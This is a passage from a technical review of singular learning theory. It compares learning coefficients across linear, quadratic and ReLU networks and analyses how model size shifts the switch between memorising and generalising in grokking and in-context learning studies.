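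*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out that the coefficient depends on the target only through the target's rank. A weak third direction therefore adds as much complexity as a strong one, and to leading order its strength affects the crossover only through the loss gap. Inferring the rank from data also requires a complexity penalty that itself depends on the unknown rank.

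### Depth in linear networks

Aoyagi's general formula covers any number of layers. The next table applies it to networks with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and 10 units in each hidden layer. The number of layers is the number of weight matrices, and the loss gap is again 0.01.

| Layers | Parameters | λ, rank 1 | λ, rank 3 | Complexity gap | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | none: B at every n |
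| 2 | 200 | 40 | 44 | 4 | about 3,230 |
| 3 | 300 | 36.5 | 42 | 5.5 | about 4,640 |
| 5 | 500 | 34 | 40.5 | 6.5 | about 5,610 |
| 9 | 900 | 32 | 39.5 | 7.5 | about 6,600 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 32 | 39.5 | 7.5 | about 6,600 |

Here the coefficients fall as the network grows. All these networks can compute the same functions, but a deeper one has more ways to write the zero part of the target as a product of matrices. The rank-one solution gains more from this because its zero part is larger, so the gap widens and the crossover moves later. Once the number of layers reaches $d-r$, further layers make no difference, and the coefficient stays at

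$$\lambda=\frac{r(2d-r)}{2}+\frac{(d-r)(d-r+1)}{4}.$$

Extra width moves the crossover earlier in these networks and extra depth moves it later, although both increase the parameter count. But if every hidden layer has more than $2d-r$ units, the coefficient is $d^2/2$ at any depth. For example, with 10 inputs, 10 outputs and at least 20 units in each hidden layer, both solutions have a coefficient of 50, so adding layers doesn't create a gap.

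These values belong to the most degenerate parameter settings that compute the target. Other settings can compute the same function with a higher coefficient. Lehalleur and Rimányi worked out the geometry behind this in 2024, and Hitchcock and Hoogland use it to calculate the coefficient at any optimal setting of a linear network whose layers all have the same width. The coefficient is lowest where every weight matrix, and every product of neighbouring matrices, has the same rank as the target.

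The two-layer network with 10 hidden units and a rank-one target can compute the same function with different values of $\lambda$, depending on how its spare weights are set. If both matrices have rank one and all spare weights are zero, $\lambda$ is 40. If the spare units have random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, the first matrix is almost surely invertible. Changing the second matrix alone can then produce any small change in the product, so the loss depends on all 100 of its entries and $\lambda$ is 50. A region that contains both kinds of setting has the lower value, 40, because the more degenerate points dominate its volume.

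Linear networks may understate how degenerate other networks can be. In a linear network, $\lambda$ is exactly half the number of independent conditions that define the set of best parameters near the point. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that for other models, half that number is only an upper bound on $\lambda$. In the one-parameter lookup-table model described earlier, the best point satisfies one condition, $w=0$, so the bound is 1/2, but $\lambda$ is 1/16.

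### Quadratic networks that learn modular addition

In the linear and ReLU examples so far, the new units were not needed. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) considers networks in which every unit contributes. These networks learn addition modulo a prime $p$ with squared-error loss. The input has $2p$ coordinates, all zero except for a 1 marking each of the two numbers. The $K$ hidden units square their inputs, and there are no biases.

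A hidden unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weights $v$ adds $v_c\,(w\cdot x)^2$ to the score of answer $c$. It has $2p$ incoming and $p$ outgoing weights. Multiplying $w$ by $\alpha$ and dividing $v$ by $\alpha^2$ changes nothing, so small changes to the $3p$ weights can affect the function in $3p-1$ independent ways. If the units are in general position, meaning that no special relation makes their effects overlap, the total is $K(3p-1)$ and

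$$\lambda=\frac{K(3p-1)}{2}.$$

The growth stops when the units can already produce every set of $p$ quadratic functions of the inputs. In a simpler version with one output, $D$ inputs and biases, a general quadratic function has $(D+1)(D+2)/2$ coefficients. With 10 inputs that is 66, so the learning coefficient can't exceed half of that, 33, in this calculation. It is 23 for a network with 5 units, all in use, and 33 for one with 10. If the quadratic part of the target has full rank, it is still 33 with 100 units, although the network then has 1,201 parameters. Spare units don't raise the learning coefficient in that case because the other units can already make every change to the function that the spare ones could.

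Cullen and colleagues trained networks with several values of $p$ and width $K$ and estimated the coefficient $\lambda$ at the end of training. The estimate rose linearly with $K$ at fixed $p$, and with $p$ at fixed $K$, even though networks of every width eventually generalised. They conclude that a wide network isn't just a small network plus redundant units, since they would expect such a solution to have the same $\lambda$ at every width.

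That inference is weaker than it looks. In a quadratic network, a spare unit's contribution vanishes only if $v$ or $w$ is zero. Near that point the excess loss scales as $|v|^2|w|^4$, so the $p$ outgoing weights give a coefficient of $p/2$ and the $2p$ incoming weights give $2p/4$, which is also $p/2$. A copied solution's coefficient can therefore rise by up to $p/2$ per spare unit, and the linear networks above show that copying can raise it a lot. A straight line in $K$ is compatible with a slope of $(3p-1)/2$ for units in use or a smaller slope for spare ones. The estimates can't distinguish the two slopes, because their absolute size depends heavily on the sampler's settings.

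The formula also can't hold at every width used in the experiments. With $p=53$ there are 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so 148,877 numbers determine the expected loss. For a network with 1,024 units, the formula implies $1024\times158=161{,}792$ independent directions, which is more than the number of outputs they could change. The formula overcounts because the inputs are too restricted to distinguish all quadratic functions. The same counting method can therefore give a coefficient of at most about 74,400, compared with the formula's 80,896, and it reaches this ceiling at about 940 units.

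### Whether the generalising solution is simpler

Cullen and colleagues use these formulas to argue that the generalising solution has a lower coefficient than the memorising one. For memorisation, they assume that training fits only the outgoing weights and barely changes the random incoming ones. The $pK$ outgoing weights give a coefficient between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$, which is 2,783 to 27,136 for $p=53$ and $K=1024$. The upper end applies here because squared sums of random weights can produce any function of the two numbers, so all 1,024 units provide independent features.

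Compared directly, 80,896 for generalising and 27,136 for memorising is the wrong way round for their argument. The formula for the generalising solution assumes that all units are distinct and in use. If only $K_{\text{eff}}$ of them are, Cullen and colleagues replace $K$ with $K_{\text{eff}}$. The generalising solution then has the lower coefficient only if

$$\frac{K_{\text{eff}}}{K}<\frac{p}{3p-1}\approx\frac13,$$

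which means at most 343 of the 1,024 units.

But the count for generalising includes all 162,816 weights, while the count for memorising includes only the 54,272 outgoing ones. Letting the incoming weights vary too can only add directions. The networks trained on 40% of the input pairs, so about 59,550 outputs determine the training loss, which is the relevant loss for a memorising solution. Counting independent directions therefore gives between 27,136 and about 29,800 for memorising when all weights can vary. The threshold for the generalising solution rises only slightly, from 343 effective units to about 377, so the condition of roughly one third still applies.

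The Fourier solution could meet this condition. If a unit uses a single frequency, its incoming weights lie in a four-dimensional space (a sine and a cosine for each of the two numbers) and its outgoing weights in a two-dimensional one. However many units share that frequency, small changes to their weights can change the network's function, to first order, in at most $26p-32$ independent directions, or 1,346 for $p=53$. About 8.5 units in general position would give the same number. All 26 frequencies together therefore give at most as many directions as about 221 such units, which is well below the threshold.

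This calculation counts only first-order effects, but weight changes that affect the output only to second order can also raise $\lambda$, as can spare units. The calculation implies that the first-order count stops growing at a few hundred units. If the measured $\lambda$ keeps growing linearly beyond that width, either the trained networks are not exact Fourier solutions or higher-order effects account for the growth.

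Measurements during training support the proposed ordering more directly than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues trained 100 networks with $p=53$ and $K=1024$ from different random starts. The networks soon fitted their training pairs but failed on the held-out pairs for a long time. The estimated learning coefficient peaked during this period, fell as held-out accuracy rose sharply, and kept falling after training and held-out accuracy had both levelled off. All the estimates use the same sampler settings, so the decline is more informative than the absolute values. A 2023 hackathon project by Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob had already estimated learning coefficients for modular addition, and Cullen and colleagues describe its results as similar.

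### Copies and solutions that use the extra width

The ReLU bound is independent of width and the quadratic formula grows in proportion to it because they apply to different kinds of solution. The ReLU bound is for a copy whose new units are off, while the quadratic formula is for a solution in which each new unit has its own effect on the output. The activation function also matters, because it determines how much a spare unit adds to the learning coefficient.

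| Network | New unit | Added to λ |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bounded or non-negative inputs | Spare | Nothing, in the upper bound |
| ReLU, unbounded inputs, first hidden layer | Spare | At most $H_3^*/2$ |
| Linear, two layers | Spare | $(d-r)/2$ for the first, falling to zero |
| Quadratic, $p$ outputs | Spare | At most $p/2$ |
| Quadratic, $p$ outputs | In use, general position | $(3p-1)/2$ |

A ReLU network learning modular addition would fall in the first row because its inputs are only zeros and ones. If 100 ReLU units were enough to reproduce the target for $p=53$, the small network would have 16,053 parameters, and the bound would be about 8,030 for any wider network.

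A forecast has to take the loss and the coefficient $\lambda$ from the same version of a solution. Suppose that a narrow ReLU network has a simple solution A with $\lambda=10$ and a rule-based solution B with $\lambda=110$ and a loss 0.02 lower than A's. In a network twice as wide, A has the same loss and $\lambda$, but a version of B that uses all the new units has $\lambda=210$ and a loss 0.03 lower than A's.

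| Reading of B in the wider network | Complexity gap | Loss gap | Crossover with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 100 | 0.02 | about 54,500 |
| Uses all units | 200 | 0.03 | about 74,800 |
| Mixed: λ of the copy, loss of the larger version | 100 | 0.03 | about 34,900 |

The crossover moves earlier under the mixed forecast but not under either consistent reading. It is easy to mix the readings by mistake, for instance by taking the loss from a scaling curve and the coefficient from a bound for copied networks.

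The wider network contains both versions of B, so both compete with A for posterior weight. By the hull argument, the copy overtakes A at about 54,500 examples, and the version that uses all units overtakes the copy at about 116,700. The posterior never switches directly from A to the version that uses all units, because the copy already outweighs both at 74,800, where that switch would occur. To leading order, a more elaborate version of B can't delay the switch away from A as long as the simple copy is still available without an added penalty.

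Gradient descent may not find the copy, because every unit in a wide network starts with random weights and can learn something. If the trained networks of Cullen and colleagues use units in proportion to their width, training misses copies that are more degenerate, have a similar data loss, and would get more weight in the posterior. Cullen and colleagues present their theory as an account of which solution gets the most posterior weight, and they leave its link to training open.

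## Memorising against generalising in modular arithmetic, by model size

A small transformer trained to add modulo 113 on a fraction of all possible sums often fits those examples early but still fails on the other sums. If training continues with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), accuracy on the unseen sums can jump to nearly 100% thousands of steps later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

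### A crossover without a loss gap

In the crossover equation, the simpler solution has a higher loss on every example, so each new example widens the gap in total loss. In grokking, the memorising solution and the rule both fit the training examples almost perfectly, so their training losses hardly differ. The memorising solution has a high expected loss on new sums, but those sums affect neither the posterior nor gradient descent.

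What changes with the amount of data is the cost of memorising. A correct rule needs no change when another example arrives, whereas a memorising solution has to store it. Suppose that the rule costs $g$ however many examples there are, and that storage costs $m$ per example. The two costs are equal at

$$n_{\text{crit}} = \frac{g}{m},$$

and the rule is cheaper above that number. Both $g$ and $m$ can depend on model size. With $g=600$ and $m=0.2$, the threshold is 3,000 examples. A larger network that lowers $g$ to 450 and leaves $m$ alone has a threshold of 2,250. If it also halves $m$, the threshold rises to 4,500, although both solutions have become cheaper. As in the size rule, the outcome depends on which quantity changes by the larger factor, but here there is no loss gap and no logarithm.

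The free energy formula doesn't cover this case directly. It applies to a single region of parameter space as the dataset grows, but the parameters that memorise 2,001 examples form a different region from those that memorise 2,000.

### Efficiency and the critical dataset size

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue that training with weight decay shifts a network towards more efficient solutions, which produce high scores for the correct answers with a small weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Raising these scores can lower the cross-entropy loss even when every answer is already right, but higher scores usually need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. On this account, grokking requires a rule that is more efficient than memorising but slower to learn.

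Adding a training example can't, on average, make the trained network more efficient, because a more efficient network would also have been the better solution for the smaller dataset. If the old network already predicts the new example, nothing has to change. Otherwise, the new network needs extra weight. Memorising solutions should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, while the generalising solution's efficiency should stay the same. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two are equally efficient.

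Varma and colleagues tested this on one-layer transformers of width 128 that learned addition modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible sums. They trained some networks on random labels, so that these could only memorise. They trained others on large datasets to get networks that used only the rule, and checked that over 95% of the output's size came from the Fourier waves described earlier. The memorising networks needed a larger weight norm to reach the same score as the dataset grew, while the rule-based networks did not. Both kinds varied a lot between random starts, and the best memorising networks were more efficient than the rule-based ones.

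Their simplified model of the competition also suggests that depth matters. Suppose that multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^\kappa$, as happens in a ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers and no biases. A solution that contributes a score $w$ then needs a squared norm proportional to $w^{2/\kappa}$. For $\kappa$ above 2, the squared norm grows more slowly than $w$, so using only the more efficient solution gives the smallest total squared norm for a given score. For $\kappa$ below 2, a mixture gives the smallest total. With $\kappa=1.2$ and a memorising solution that needs twice the rule's norm for the same score, the rule contributes eight times as much of the score as the memorising solution in the best mixture. If real networks behave like this, the switch should be more abrupt in deeper ones.

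A network that has learned the rule should lose it if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues confirmed this and named it ungrokking. Accuracy on unseen sums fell sharply to near zero once the dataset was small enough, and the curves were nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay. This fits the theory, in which the threshold dataset size doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, as long as there is some.

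The threshold did depend on where training started. One network that started from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples, whereas networks that had first learned the rule from the full dataset reached it with 800 to 1,000. The networks that had first learned the rule also ended with a lower training loss than the randomly started ones, so random starts had led to a worse solution. A threshold measured from random starts can therefore be twice the size at which the two solutions have the same loss. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an oversimplified concept.

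### A threshold that falls with hidden size

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, repeated the experiment using one-layer transformers with hidden sizes (the width of the vectors passed between layers) from 32 to 64. They trained the networks on 2,000 to 4,000 sums modulo 113 and averaged the results over 11 random seeds, which set the starting weights. Every network soon fitted its training examples. Doubling the hidden size from 32 to 64 cut the number of examples needed for nearly perfect accuracy on unseen sums by a quarter, from 4,000 (31% of all sums) to 3,000 (23%). The sizes in between followed the same trend.

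The ratio $g/m$ fell by a quarter. We can't tell from the accuracies whether $g$, the term for the rule, fell or $m$, the term for storage, rose.

Huang and colleagues also measured how much each network could memorise. They gave all 12,769 sums random labels, using the same label for $a+b$ and $b+a$, and found that larger networks fitted more of them. As networks grow, memorising capacity rises and the critical dataset size falls, and the two curves cross to give four regimes.

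| Regime | Number of examples | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | Above the memorising capacity | The network memorises some examples, then generalises partly while its training accuracy rises too | Hidden size 8, 3,000 examples |
| Ungrokking | Below both curves | The network memorises everything and never generalises | Hidden size 32, 2,600 examples |
| Semi-grokking | Close to the critical size | The network generalises late and only partly | Hidden size 32, 3,000 examples |
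| Grokking | Above the critical size, within capacity | The network generalises late and almost perfectly | Hidden size 64, 3,000 examples |

The crossover in the progression regime is of the earlier kind. A network that can't store all its examples can't reach zero training loss by memorising, so it generalises because learning the rule lowers the loss. The weight norms support this reading, since the norm rose as the network began to generalise in the progression runs but fell in the grokking runs. As network size increases, the crossover can therefore change from one driven by loss to one driven by weight norm.

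With the dataset fixed at 2,600 examples, accuracy on unseen sums first rose with hidden size, fell to zero between 24 and 40, and then rose again. This pattern resembles double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow. Larger networks therefore seem to memorise if the experiment stops at a hidden size of 32, and to generalise if it starts there. With 3,000 examples accuracy only dipped between 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it rose throughout.

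Huang and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the task to $(a+b)^2$ modulo 113. Swapping $a$ and $b$ still doesn't change the answer, so they expected storing the examples to be as hard as before, but the rule is more complicated. In the notation above, $g$ rises and $m$ stays the same, so the threshold should move up. With 3,000 examples, the dip became deeper and accuracy reached zero at a hidden size of 24.

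### Adding data that no rule can explain

The same researchers then mixed 3,000 addition problems with 3,000 to 6,000 subtraction problems with random answers, which the network could only memorise. They tried networks from one layer with hidden size 64 to eight layers with hidden size 1,024, and kept the best of three runs for each. The networks generalised on addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than a network that learned only addition.

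The number seems to be the ratio between the sizes of the largest and smallest networks. If the layers have the usual proportions, the smallest has about 64,000 parameters and the largest about 101 million, a ratio of nearly 1,580. If so, generalisation appeared near the top of the size range.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a network must have enough capacity for all the random answers before it can spare parameters for the rule, but capacity alone can't account for the size needed to generalise. Storing all 9,000 answers takes about 61,000 bits. Even at 0.5 bits per parameter, the lowest capacity in the earlier measurements, 123,000 parameters would be enough, about 800 times fewer than the largest network has. More random data should also have made a shortage of capacity worse, but the amount made little difference. When Huang and colleagues gave the two kinds of data separate parameters,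 networks generalised at smaller sizes, which points towards interference between the two.

### A threshold that rises with hidden size

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, found the opposite trend. They studied modular addition, classifying IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews as positive or negative, and question answering. They varied model size only on the film reviews, training on 10% to 100% of 21,072 reviews with hidden sizes from 16 to 256 and two to six layers.

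Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the smallest number of examples with which a network fits its training data and reaches a chosen accuracy on new data. For the film reviews they chose 80%, and the best networks reached about 87%. Networks with a larger hidden size or more layers needed a larger share of the reviews to reach 80%, and their accuracy averaged over all the dataset sizes was lower. They stress that their threshold differs from that of Varma and colleagues, which marks the point where memorising and generalising are equally strong.

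On modular addition, Zhu and colleagues' results agree with the falling trend. Their network of width 128 generalised from 2,000 sums but stayed below 50% accuracy with 1,500. If each doubling of hidden size cuts the threshold by a quarter, as it did between 32 and 64, a network of width 128 should need about 2,250 sums. The match is only approximate because the comparison uses two different training set-ups. The disagreement is therefore between addition and film reviews, though they tested only one model size on addition.

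Their method for producing grokking on reviews may also explain part of the trend. They multiplied all the starting weights by ten and used a weak weight decay of 0.01. The network then memorises first and generalises only after weight decay has shrunk the weights to a suitable norm. Zhu and colleagues estimate this time as

$$t \approx \frac{\log(w_0/w^*)}{\gamma},$$

where $w_0$ is the initial norm, $w^*$ the norm at which the network generalises, and $\gamma$ the rate of shrinkage. With their settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by a factor of about $1-10^{-5}$ per step. If $w_0$ grows as the square root of the hidden size, then going from 16 to 256 multiplies it by four, which adds $\log 4/10^{-5}$, or about 139,000 steps. Their one-layer network of width 128 generalised after about 350,000 steps, so the difference is large. It would be smaller if $w^*$ also grows with the network.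 With a limited number of steps, larger networks could fail because they haven't finished shrinking, even if they don't need more data.

### Racing two training times

Varma and colleagues compared how efficient the solutions are once training has settled, while Yiding Song and Hanming Ye, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, asked which one a network reaches first. Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers on division modulo a prime $p$, using half of all pairs as training data. For each network, they measured the generalising time $T_{\text{gen}}$, the number of epochs (passes over the data) until it got 99% of the unseen pairs right. They also measured the memorising time $T_{\text{mem}}$, the number of epochs until training accuracy reached 99% on random data with the same number of bits to store.

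The memorising time depends mainly on how full the network is. Song and Ye measure this against their networks' capacity, which is 0.785 bits per parameter by the method of Morris and colleagues. For $n$ examples, a vocabulary of $V$ symbols and $P$ parameters, the fraction of capacity in use is

$$f = \frac{n\log_2 V}{0.785\,P}.$$

Memorising times for different moduli and widths fell roughly on a single curve,

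$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\,e^{11.11 f},$$

for $f$ between 0.018 and 0.513. For modulus 113, the training set has 6,328 pairs and 115 symbols, which makes about 43,300 bits.

| Width | Parameters | f | Memorising time from the formula | Measured, in two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 113,512 | 0.486 | 2,670 epochs | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 64 | 146,112 | 0.378 | 800 | 814 on average |
| 216 | 1,543,752 | 0.036 | 18 | 17 on average |

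The formula works well for the two larger networks but underestimates the time for the smallest by a factor of about four. The fit leaves out runs that didn't finish within 5,000 epochs, about a quarter of the total, so it underestimates the time for nearly full networks.

The generalising time also falls with size, roughly as $P^{-1.11}$. In a small network, memorising takes longer than generalising, so the network generalises without delay even if it has the capacity to memorise the data. The memorising time falls faster as the network grows, and from about the size where it drops below the generalising time, the network groks, memorising first and generalising later. Here "consistent grokking" means that generalising came after memorising in all ten random seeds.

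Over ten moduli from 97 to 139, the model size at which the measured memorising and generalising times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began, but it was typically 48% larger. The two sizes are not independent, because the generalising time and the delay come from the same accuracy curves. The evidence is thinner for other settings. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could locate both sizes in only 19 of 42 cases, and the crossing gave no detectable improvement over a prediction from the modulus and weight decay alone. When they varied depth, they located both in only 2 of 25 cases.

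### The modulus beyond which no size groks

Extending the two curves to larger moduli gives a forecast. Song and Ye fitted

$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{a}P^{-b}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{\gamma f},$$

with $b\approx1.11$, $B\approx2.94$ and $\gamma\approx15.5$. The last two differ from the values above because this fit uses another range of $f$. Setting the times equal and writing $x=\gamma f$ gives

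$$x - b\log x = R(p),$$

where $R(p)$ collects everything that depends only on the modulus. The left side has its minimum at $x=b$, so there is no solution if $R(p)$ is below $b(1-\log b)$, about 0.99. $R(p)$ falls as $p$ grows and reaches that value at $p\approx168$.

The reason is that, in the formula, memorising never takes fewer than about three epochs, however large the network, while generalising keeps getting faster as the network grows. The number of bits to memorise grows a little faster than $p^2$, so with a larger modulus a network must be larger before it can memorise quickly, and by then it generalises even more quickly. Above a modulus of 168, no network of any size should grok consistently, though it can still learn the rule without memorising first.

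Song and Ye tested this forecast at moduli 197 and 199, with 10 seeds for each of 18 or 19 widths. No width had a delay in all ten seeds, and at 199 only 30 of the 190 runs had any delay. The forecast is less accurate near its boundary, where they found five cases of consistent grokking at moduli 173, 181 and 191. All three moduli fall within the uncertainty range for the critical modulus, 149 to 193.

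The test supports the trend more than the explanation. When Song and Ye measured both times directly with five seeds, the curves crossed at all six moduli they tried from 173 to 197, although the fitted formulas predict no crossing. At modulus 197, the curves crossed at about 12 million parameters, but they did not cross in 16% of resamplings. The result also depends on requiring a delay in every seed. When they separately tried width 316 at modulus 197, eight of ten seeds had a delay.

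### What each study held fixed

| Study | Sizes compared | Training data | Weight decay | Training length | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues | Width 128 only | Up to 2,050 sums, or all of them | 1.0, then varied | Tens of millions of epochs in some runs | Not tested |
| Huang and colleagues | Hidden size 32 to 64 | 2,000 to 4,000 sums | Present | Tens of thousands of epochs in some runs | Needs fewer examples |
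| Zhu and colleagues | Hidden size 16 to 256, two to six layers | 10% to 100% of 21,072 reviews | 0.01 | Hundreds of thousands of steps | Needs more examples |
| Song and Ye | Width 10 to 1,000 | Half of all pairs | 1.0 | At most 5,000 epochs | Starts to memorise first |

Training length alone could reverse the direction in which the threshold changes with model size. Varma and colleagues note that the time to grok rises faster than exponentially as the dataset shrinks, so a slower network needs more data to generalise within a fixed number of epochs. In modular arithmetic, larger networks generalise faster. A limited run would therefore make the threshold fall with size, as Huang and colleagues found, even if neither solution's loss changed with size. On the film reviews, larger networks start further from the norm at which they generalise, which could make the threshold rise with size.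 Longer runs, or runs that start from the generalising solution, would separate the effect of training speed from that of loss.

The strength of weight decay matters for the same reason. According to Varma and colleagues, it shouldn't move the threshold, but they tested this at only one width and on networks that had already learned the rule. It does change how long generalising takes, which Song and Ye found scaled roughly as the inverse square root of weight decay at modulus 113. Lowering weight decay from 1.0 to 0.01 therefore makes generalising take about ten times as long.

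The choice of task could also reverse the trend. Addition has an exact rule that a small network can represent, and extra width does not make that rule more accurate. Film reviews have no exact rule, so a larger network has more ways to be partly right, and crossing the 80% line need not mark a switch between two solutions.

Song and Ye held the data fraction fixed, which ties the size of the dataset to the modulus. At modulus 197, they also varied the fraction. With half the pairs (19,306 examples), no width grokked consistently. Consistent grokking began at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the pairs, 214,000 with 30% and 107,000 with 25%. Less data makes memorising quicker, so a smaller network can memorise before it learns the rule. This is compatible with the falling threshold of Huang and colleagues, which concerns whether a network ever learns the rule.

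### Weight norm and the learning coefficient

None of the four studies measured the learning coefficient $\lambda$. Three measured accuracy, training time or total weight norm, and Varma and colleagues compared the norms of the two solutions. Norm and $\lambda$ can rank solutions differently by simplicity. For example, the rescaling of a ReLU unit described earlier leaves $\lambda$ unchanged but raises the sum of squared weights from 2 to 4.25 if the squared weights on each side of the unit initially sum to 1.

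Efficiency fits into the free energy more naturally as a loss gap. Training with weight decay minimises roughly $L_n(w)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the decay. Over $n$ examples, the norm term adds up to $\frac{n\alpha}{2}\|w\|^2$, so a given difference in squared norm between the memorising solution and the rule contributes in proportion to $n$, as a loss gap does. This difference changes sign at the critical dataset size. The penalty also adds curvature in flat directions, except those that leave the norm unchanged. This pushes both learning coefficients towards half the number of parameters and should narrow the complexity gap.

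If $\lambda$ without the penalty determined $g$ and $m$, the threshold might well rise with width. In the quadratic networks of Cullen and colleagues, the estimated $\lambda$ of the trained solution grew in proportion to width, while the number of training outputs limits the $\lambda$ of the memorising solution. Once the memorising solution reaches that limit, $g$ keeps growing with width and $m$ doesn't. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in transformers.

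## How width moves the switch from generalising to memorising in transformers that learn from context

A trained transformer can often learn a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. For example, given a few pairs $(x,y)$ from an unknown linear function, it may predict $y$ for the next $x$. If all its training sequences came from a fixed set of $D$ tasks, it can do this in two ways. The generalising solution infers the task from the examples alone, so it also works on tasks outside the set. The memorising solution stores the $D$ tasks and uses the examples only to recognise which of them produced the sequence.

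Here the memorising solution has the lower training loss, unlike in grokking, and it is also more complex once $D$ is large. The crossover equation therefore applies directly, with the generalising solution as A and the memorising solution as B. More data should move a network from generalising to memorising, the reverse of what happens in grokking.

### Where the loss gap comes from

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, by Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), each task is a vector of eight random numbers. A sequence contains 16 pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is another random vector of eight numbers and $y$ is its dot product with the task vector, plus a little noise. The generalising solution is ridge regression, least squares with a small penalty on the size of the estimate. The memorising solution averages the $D$ stored task vectors, giving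 more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far.

Before the first pair, ridge regression guesses zero, while the memorising solution guesses the average of the stored vectors. This lowers its squared error by $8/D$ on average, which is 0.5 for 16 tasks and 0.03 for 256. Its advantage grows after a few pairs. Four pairs are usually enough to identify the right task among a few hundred, but they give ridge regression no information about four of the eight directions, so its squared error is about 4. By the end of the sequence, both methods have identified the task. The gap closes as $D$ goes to infinity, because the stored tasks then fill the space that ridge regression assumes.

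Raventós, Paul and colleagues reported in 2023 that fully trained transformers match the memorising solution when the number of tasks $D$ is small and ridge regression when $D$ is large. The value of $D$ at which this changes is the task-diversity threshold. Kirsch and colleagues had seen a similar effect in image classification, and He and colleagues found one in modular arithmetic in 2024.

Carroll and colleagues reproduced the threshold with two-layer transformers of 2.65 million parameters. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising solution, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. With 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again. These networks generalised before they memorised, as we would expect from the crossover equation if training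 steps play the role of sample size.

### The learning coefficient in linear regression

Carroll and colleagues explain this sequence with the two leading terms of the free energy. When there are very few tasks, they expect the memorising solution to have lower loss and a lower learning coefficient $\lambda$, so it should be preferred at every sample size. With an intermediate number of tasks, its $\lambda$ is higher, so the preference switches from generalising to memorising as the sample size grows. With many tasks, the gap in $\lambda$ is large and the gap in loss is small, so the crossover comes too late for the training run to reach it.

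Their measurements partly agree. The loss gap between the two ideal methods shrank as $D$ grew, and each trained network's loss was close to that of the method it matched. The estimated $\lambda$ of the memorising networks rose with $D$ and passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where temporary generalisation began, but it stopped rising above 32 tasks. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only approximate the memorising solution.

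Carroll and colleagues could estimate $\lambda$ only for solutions that training reached, because an ideal method has no learning coefficient of its own. Training never reached the memorising solution above the threshold, so the complexity gap is unknown in the range where it is needed for a forecast. The sampling runs behind these estimates had also not fully settled for networks trained on few tasks, which are the ones that memorise.

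Tracking $\lambda$ during training gave mixed support. For some of the smaller intermediate values of $D$, the estimate of $\lambda$ jumped at about the time the network began to lose its ability to generalise. For the larger intermediate values the jump was weak or absent, though a general fall in $\lambda$ across all the runs may have hidden it.

Carroll and colleagues varied model size from one attention head and a width of 128 to four heads and a width of 512, always with two layers. The threshold rose slightly with size, and all four networks otherwise behaved alike. They couldn't tell whether the threshold rose because larger networks store the tasks more accurately, which widens the loss gap, or because they store them in a more degenerate way, which narrows the complexity gap.

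### A formula for the switch

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) replaces $\lambda$ with a measure of complexity that doesn't depend on the network, and tests it on three families of tasks.

| Family | Each task is | Generalising solution | Memorising solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | An urn with fixed proportions of several ball types | Counts the balls drawn so far, plus one of each type | Works out which stored urn the balls came from |
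| Linear regression | A vector of coefficients | Ridge regression | Averages stored vectors, weighted by fit |
| Classification | An item with one of two labels | Finds the matching item in the context and copies its label | Recalls the item's label |

For each family, they trained small transformers on 4 to 4,096 tasks, usually for 100,000 steps. They scored how close each network's predictions were to the two solutions, from 0 (generalising) to 1 (memorising). After a short initial period, the networks behaved like either solution or a mixture of the two.

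Their formula gives the log-odds of memorising against generalising after $N$ training steps:

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\Delta K^{\beta},\qquad \Delta K^{\beta}=\log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the loss gap between the two ideal solutions, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the numbers of bits needed to write down the memorising and the generalising solution. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate each number by compressing a short program for the solution, together with any table of tasks it needs, with four compression programs and taking the size of the smallest file.

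The exponent $1-\alpha$ comes from assuming that the loss falls towards its final value as $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of training steps. The total excess loss over $N$ steps is then proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which is treated as the effective amount of data. With $\alpha=0.5$, four times as many steps count as only twice as much data.

Setting $\eta=0$ gives the step at which the network should switch:

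$$N^*=\left[\frac{\Delta K^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The switch depends on the ratio of a complexity gap to a loss gap, as in the crossover equation, but here the exponent amplifies changes in that ratio. With $\alpha=0.5$, doubling the ratio quadruples $N^*$, whereas in the crossover equation it slightly more than doubles $n^*$.

### Why steps can't count as full examples

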